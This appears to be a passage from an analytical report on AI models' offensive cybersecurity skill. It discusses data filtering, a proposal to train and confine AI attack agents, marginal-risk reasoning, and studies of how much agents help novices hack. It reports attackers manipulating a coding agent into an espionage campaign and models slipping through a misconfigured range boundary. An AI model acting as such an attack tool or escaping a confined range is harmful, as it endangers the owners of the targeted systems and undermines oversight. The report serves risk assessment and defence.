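This gap may not matter much for biology. O'Brien and colleagues note that someone who can find the right document for the model can also read it without the model's help. The gap is more serious in computer security, because a model that attacks software always works with information in front of it. It reads the source code, runs commands and sees the error messages. In Moonshot's test, it also gets a hint. A manual or the target itself may supply facts missing from the model's training.

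Putting missing facts in the prompt doesn't give a model the ability to work through a long problem. The biology questions tested little more than reading, because a non-expert with the abstract could answer them easily. But GPT-5.4 mini failed most of Du and colleagues' tasks even when it had the solution material.

### From facts to skills

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for unwanted behaviour that depends on precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, such as the properties of a particular virus. They doubt that it works for general tendencies, such as producing toxic text, which need no particular facts. Other researchers who filtered out toxic text found that doing so sometimes made their models easier to manipulate.

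Threat modelling falls partly into each group. Some of it is precise knowledge, such as the six STRIDE categories and the names of attackers' techniques. A filter could remove this knowledge, but a user could easily restore the STRIDE categories by putting the table from earlier in this account into a prompt. The rest is the habit of asking how someone might misuse a thing, which isn't confined to a small set of documents. A keyword filter for security terms would miss a passage about mail-order ants, as in Schneier's example, or a bug report, or a discussion of loopholes in a contract. Removing every text from which a model could learn the habit would also remove a great deal of ordinary writing.

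Specialised exploitation may be closer to biology in this respect. The methods for getting past a particular Linux kernel protection are precise, and relatively few documents describe them. Removing those documents from pretraining might hold back even a model that is excellent at programming. Moonshot's experiment doesn't test this, because K3.1 Pro kept K3's pretraining.

The Wikipedia experiment suggests another reason for doubt. The models did not regain the filtered biology knowledge when they trained on unrelated text. For a security-filtered model, the equivalent harmless training would be ordinary coding practice, which may be what made Opus 5 a much better attacker than Opus 4.8. If coding practice alone can build attack skill, a customer who fine-tunes a filtered model on a company's own software might unintentionally restore part of that skill.

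How much training a model needs to relearn an ability would be harder to interpret in security than in biology. In biology, a quick recovery after harmless training shows that the model had the knowledge all along. In security, it could also mean that debugging and attacking are similar enough that practice at one teaches the other.

Pretraining two models that differ only in whether security material was filtered out of their training text would help to separate these explanations. Researchers would test both on threat modelling and exploitation, give both the same coding practice, and then test them again. If the filtered model started well behind and caught up, it would have learned from coding practice what the other model had learned from the security material. If it stayed behind until someone supplied the missing facts in a prompt, it would have lacked knowledge rather than skill.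 If it stayed behind even then, the filter would have removed something that neither coding practice nor supplied facts could easily replace. In that case, the findings about biological facts would apply to attack skill better than Moonshot's results suggest.

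## The proposal to teach AI agents to hack for defence

In a February 2026 position paper, Terry Yue Zhuo, who also led CTF-Dojo, and colleagues propose that defenders train AI agents to attack as well as possible and keep those agents confined. This is nearly the opposite of Moonshot's approach, which was to try to keep attack skill out of a model that anyone can download. Zhuo and colleagues argue that attackers will get the skill whatever defenders do, not that the training is safe because models already have it. Judging their argument therefore requires evidence about who can already attack what, and how cheaply.

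### Training attackers and confining them

The attacker in this proposal wants money, is technically competent and is limited mainly by human labour. Writing an exploit takes about the same work however many people use the software, so attackers have concentrated on popular programs. If agents reduce that work, obscure software becomes worth attacking too. Agents could also read a victim's files after a break-in to find what is most valuable, whereas criminals have mostly relied on generic methods such as ransomware.

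Zhuo and colleagues argue that existing safeguards cannot prevent this. They say that filtering the training data fails because many attacks come from general reasoning about a system, not from memorised exploits. The large improvement in Moonshot's filtered model is consistent with that claim. They add that fine-tuning weakens a model's refusals, and that checks on its output can miss an attack made up of steps that each look harmless.

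They make three proposals:

1. Build benchmarks that cover the whole course of an attack. Existing ones left out important stages, such as chaining several exploits together.
2. Train agents in cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practice. In early 2026, most attacking agents were general models following a workflow that people had designed.
3. Confine the trained agents. Developers would test each version and assign it to a tier that determines where it may run. The agents would work only in audited ranges cut off from the internet, and their findings would go into patches, tests and separate defensive models that developers could release.

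In the second proposal, Zhuo and colleagues want to train agents to attack because they expect the training to create new capability. They think rewarding successful attacks will lead agents to strategies that "go beyond what humans previously document". They describe models that can analyse security problems as mature, but agents trained to discover unknown flaws as "underexplored".

Parts of the paper are already out of date. It lists 28.9% as the best score on CyberGym, but TrendAI reached 97% six months later. Defenders may also need a special training programme less than it seemed, since Anthropic says that Opus 5 became good at exploitation without being trained on security tasks. Anthropic's release of Mythos Preview was a partial version of the paper's proposal. The company restricted access, giving the model first to organisations that would use it to secure their software, but did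 not deliberately train it to attack.

### The assumption that attackers will have the skill anyway

Zhuo and colleagues treat attacks by AI agents as inevitable. If such attacks were not inevitable, their plan would create a dangerous capability that might otherwise not exist.

It was already clear that attackers would use agents. Anthropic describes a state-sponsored espionage operation, which it disrupted in November 2025, in which attackers manipulated its coding agent into trying to infiltrate targets around the world with little human help. It is less clear that attackers would soon match the skill the proposed training is meant to produce. If such training was underexplored, somebody still had to work out how to do it, and any methods and practice environments that defenders published would also help attackers.

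The paper discusses three objections. The first is that the training may be too difficult, because data on real attacks are scarce and models know little about specialised security tools. Zhuo and colleagues accept this and add that keeping a successful agent in responsible hands would be even harder. The second is that criminals, who need stealth and reliability, may avoid agents. Zhuo and colleagues reply that phishing kits were unreliable at first and still made money. The third is that AI progress may stall, which they consider too risky to count on, and ten months later this objection looks weak.

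A stronger objection is that even if attackers will get the skill eventually, the programme might give it to them sooner. The confinement plan addresses this, but Zhuo and colleagues themselves warn that restricted models can leak and that others can replicate them. An agent that never leaves one organisation should be easier to guard than a commercial product, but the organisation would have to build its ranges without serious mistakes, and even specialists make them. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), a misconfigured router in Zero Energy, the better-defended network that OpenAI's newest models broke into, let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the external ones. That mistake was inside the range, but the barrier around a range can also be misconfigured.

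The cost of a leak depends on how much sooner it gives attackers the skill. Suppose a leaked agent let criminals do an extra $10 million of damage a month, and a free model would have given them the same ability six months later. The leak would then cost about $60 million. The harm is limited because attackers would eventually get the skill anyway, but it isn't zero.

### Marginal risk

The usual way to make this kind of comparison is to estimate marginal risk. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out six steps for doing so, based on threat modelling in computer security, and applies them to the danger that open-weight models would help attackers find software flaws automatically.

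| Step | Their answer for automated flaw-finding in early 2024 |
|---|---|
| Identify the threat | Individual hackers, small groups or states could automate the search for flaws |
| Existing risk | Attackers already had automatic testing tools and free attack software |
| Existing defences | Defenders use several layers of protection, search their own code and pay outsiders to report flaws |
| Evidence of added risk | They knew of no malicious users who had succeeded at this with open models |
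| Ease of new defences | Defenders can use the same models to find flaws and watch for attacks |
| Uncertainty and assumptions | Defenders keep better access to the best tools, and the balance between attack and defence does not change much |

They concluded that the marginal risk was low. The same steps led to a much more worrying conclusion about fake sexual images of real people, because open models made these far easier to produce and the available defences were poor.

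The answers for computer security have since changed. Researchers have used GLM-5.3 to attack recent versions of Firefox, and it is now much harder to assume that attack and defence will stay in balance. The steps still seem useful, though Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the steps do not weigh a release's benefits against its risks or cover dangers that nobody has thought of.

Marginal risk depends on more than whether training creates a capability. Kimi K3 completed the 32-step attack on a simulated company in one of ten attempts, while UK AISI and CAISI report that the best closed models managed six or seven. Suppose further training raised Kimi K3 to six. This would be elicitation by almost any standard, since the starting model had already succeeded once. But an attacker with one try at each of a hundred equally weak companies could expect to break into about 60 instead of about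 10. (Ten attempts are too few to measure the real rates precisely.)

Training can also bring out a skill in a model that is cheap to run and that its developer cannot monitor. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI puts the cost per task at $12.50 for Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro. At those prices, an attacker could make about 45 attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the cost of one with Claude Opus 4.5. The figures use the developers' advertised prices, so actual costs may differ.

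By contrast, a newly created ability can add very little to what attackers can already do. Even if CTF-Dojo taught Qwen3-32B things it could never have done before, the trained model still failed most of the university-level challenges, so it would hardly help a criminal who can download GLM-5.3.

The size of the existing problem also matters. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends measuring marginal risk for dangers that AI makes worse, such as cyberattacks, but as an absolute increase rather than a percentage. A 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks. Likewise, a slight improvement at a common kind of attack could do more damage than a large improvement at a rare kind.

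### How quickly open models catch up

The lag between closed and open-weight models gives a rough idea of how soon attackers will have a skill anyway. AISI estimated this lag by matching each open model with the earlier closed model that performed about equally well. It tested the models on 70 short security tasks, with five attempts at each, and on a smaller set of simulated networks.

Zhipu's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Opus 4.6 (four months older) on the short tasks and Opus 4.5 (almost seven months older) on the networks. AISI therefore puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also found the model's attack ability similar to Opus 4.6's. Barry's later estimate for GLM-5.3 is similar.

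AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it may have slightly overestimated the lag. It also warns that the result cannot be used to predict whether open models will repeat the unusually large jumps that closed models made in April 2026.

A defender with access to the best closed models therefore has about half a year to prepare before attackers can download something similar. Help Net Security reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful attack on the Zero Energy range cost $168 and took 15.4 hours, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. If the half-year lag holds, a freely available model could match Astra by around the middle of 2027. The range had no human defenders, though, so the result is a poor guide to how the models would do against an alert security team.

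Given the lag, an attacking agent of the kind the position paper proposes would give attackers little new capability if it leaked, provided it was no better than current open models. One as good as the best closed models could put attackers several months ahead, and a much better one could put them further ahead.

### From chatbots to agents

A capability may be available to everyone in principle while most people cannot use it. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, tested this for the research organisation RAND. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 participants, from novices to technical users, attempted three multi-step attacks. Half of them, chosen at random, had access to AI models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

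The models made surprisingly little difference. On the easiest attack, access to them raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 among technical participants, but the effects on completing whole attacks were generally not statistically significant. Almost nobody finished the harder attacks, with or without AI. Half of the participants with access ran into refusals, which an attacker could largely avoid by using an open-weight model.

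A few months later, RAND tried the same challenges with Claude Code, an agent that can write and run programs, using Sonnet and Opus 4.6. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) report that it solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. Participants in the earlier study had eight hours. The researchers included no meaningful security knowledge in their prompts and intervened mainly when a process got stuck.

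This is strong evidence that the agent could do the work, but weaker evidence about what novices could do with it, because the researchers ran it themselves. Sperisen and colleagues acknowledge that some people would have trouble installing Claude Code, though they expect chatbots to help with that. They also saw one model save time and money by building on what another had already done to the target, so at least some of the cost and time figures may be too low.

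Expertise may still matter on harder tasks. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) analysed 2,299 messages from people using an AI assistant in a hacking contest. Many teams eventually handed whole tasks to the assistant, and experts got better results from doing so because their prompts were more detailed. A novice may do as well as an expert when the agent can finish the task alone, but much worse when the agent needs guidance.

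RAND changed both the models and the way they worked, so its results cannot show which change mattered more. Either way, attacks that nearly all the participants had failed to carry out became cheap and quick within months. For a novice with a working agent, this matters more than whether training created the agent's skill or brought it out.

### When every release looks safe

Wallace and colleagues' warning about looking only at marginal risk becomes more serious when developers release models every few months. If each release raises the number of successful attacks by 5%, the number almost doubles after 14 releases. The blog post *marginal risk is bs* points out that a developer can reduce the increase from any one release by taking smaller steps at the same overall pace. More developers make the problem worse because each adds its own increase.

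*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* attributes the problem to the choice of baseline. A pre-AI baseline compares a new model with a world limited to, for example, 2023 technology. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available, so it rises with every release. The paper found that developers were inconsistent in saying which they used.

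Comparing a model's risk with that of a competitor's model can also lead a company to weaken its safeguards. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six companies' safety policies referred to such comparisons as of October 2025. OpenAI's policy, for example, allowed it to relax its safeguards if a rival released an equally dangerous model with weaker ones, as long as this did not meaningfully increase the overall risk and OpenAI remained more protective than the rival. Williams and colleagues argue that misuse risk stays the same only if attackers know about the rival's model, can easily switch to it and gain nothing from using both. The last condition looks especially doubtful because, in Mastermind, a small trained planner made GPT-5.5 a better attacker.

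Several replies would keep marginal risk as a measure but limit its use. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recommends setting a stable level of tolerable risk, then judging each increase against it. It also notes that better defences can keep marginal risk low as models improve. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) objects particularly to judging open-weight releases against earlier ones, because developers cannot withdraw them if total risk becomes too high. Fine-tuning after release can make the original comparison out of date, so the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls for explicit triggers for re-evaluating a model.

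If judged only against a fixed baseline such as 2023, a model weaker than GLM-5.3 could still look dangerous, even though withholding it would prevent little harm while GLM-5.3 is free to download. It seems better to also compare the model with those already available, which shows what its release would change. The fixed baseline is still useful for showing how dangerous the overall situation has become.

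The position paper uses an even more permissive baseline, because it includes skills that attackers are expected to have in future. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that if each company's baseline includes the models it expects from its competitors, all of them may behave recklessly because they expect the others to. Defenders who create attack skills because they expect others to create them anyway could do the same.

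### Foreseeing attacks and carrying them out

A model can learn to list threats and foresee harm without being rewarded for completed attacks. Zhuo and colleagues want training that does reward them, because they think tools for detecting flaws are poor at predicting how attackers will use those flaws. Defenders can learn from a working attack that a weakness is real and urgent, which they can't learn from a list. GPT-5 anticipated most of the mock bank's flaws, but its list may also have included many irrelevant threats.

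Most of the evidence on whether foresight leads to attack skill is indirect, and much of it suggests a considerable gap between the two. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* attributes the model's remaining lag behind the best closed models less to weak basic security knowledge than to difficulty sustaining long operations and adapting to setbacks. Anthropic similarly finds that the most dangerous users of its models stand out for using software that lets a model link the stages of an attack with little human input. RAND's participants had chatbots with extensive security knowledge and still rarely finished an attack, although those chatbots were older than the models in the later test.

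Mastermind is the best evidence that the gap can be small, since training only the planner made the whole system a better attacker. But the researchers rewarded plans according to how far the resulting attacks got, which isn't necessary for teaching threat modelling. The benefit also depended on the quality of the plan, since plans from an untrained model hardly helped GPT-5.4 mini, while plans based on the crash report and the developers' fix helped a lot. A list of plausible threats is probably more like the untrained model's plan, unless it is very specific.

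In a direct test, researchers would train three copies of a model, one on threat modelling, one on the same amount of unrelated technical writing and one on completed attacks. They would then compare the copies' scores on ExploitGym over many attempts. If the first copy did no better than the second, developers could be more confident that teaching threat modelling does not also make a model better at attacking.

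The two kinds of training may be hard to keep apart, because a threat list is more useful when the model can prove which threats are real. Training models to reproduce crashes seems a reasonable compromise because it confirms a flaw without taking control of anything, but it may also improve their ability to exploit flaws. After Xiaomi trained its models only to reproduce crashes, their exploitation scores rose too, and better programming skills may explain only part of the increase.
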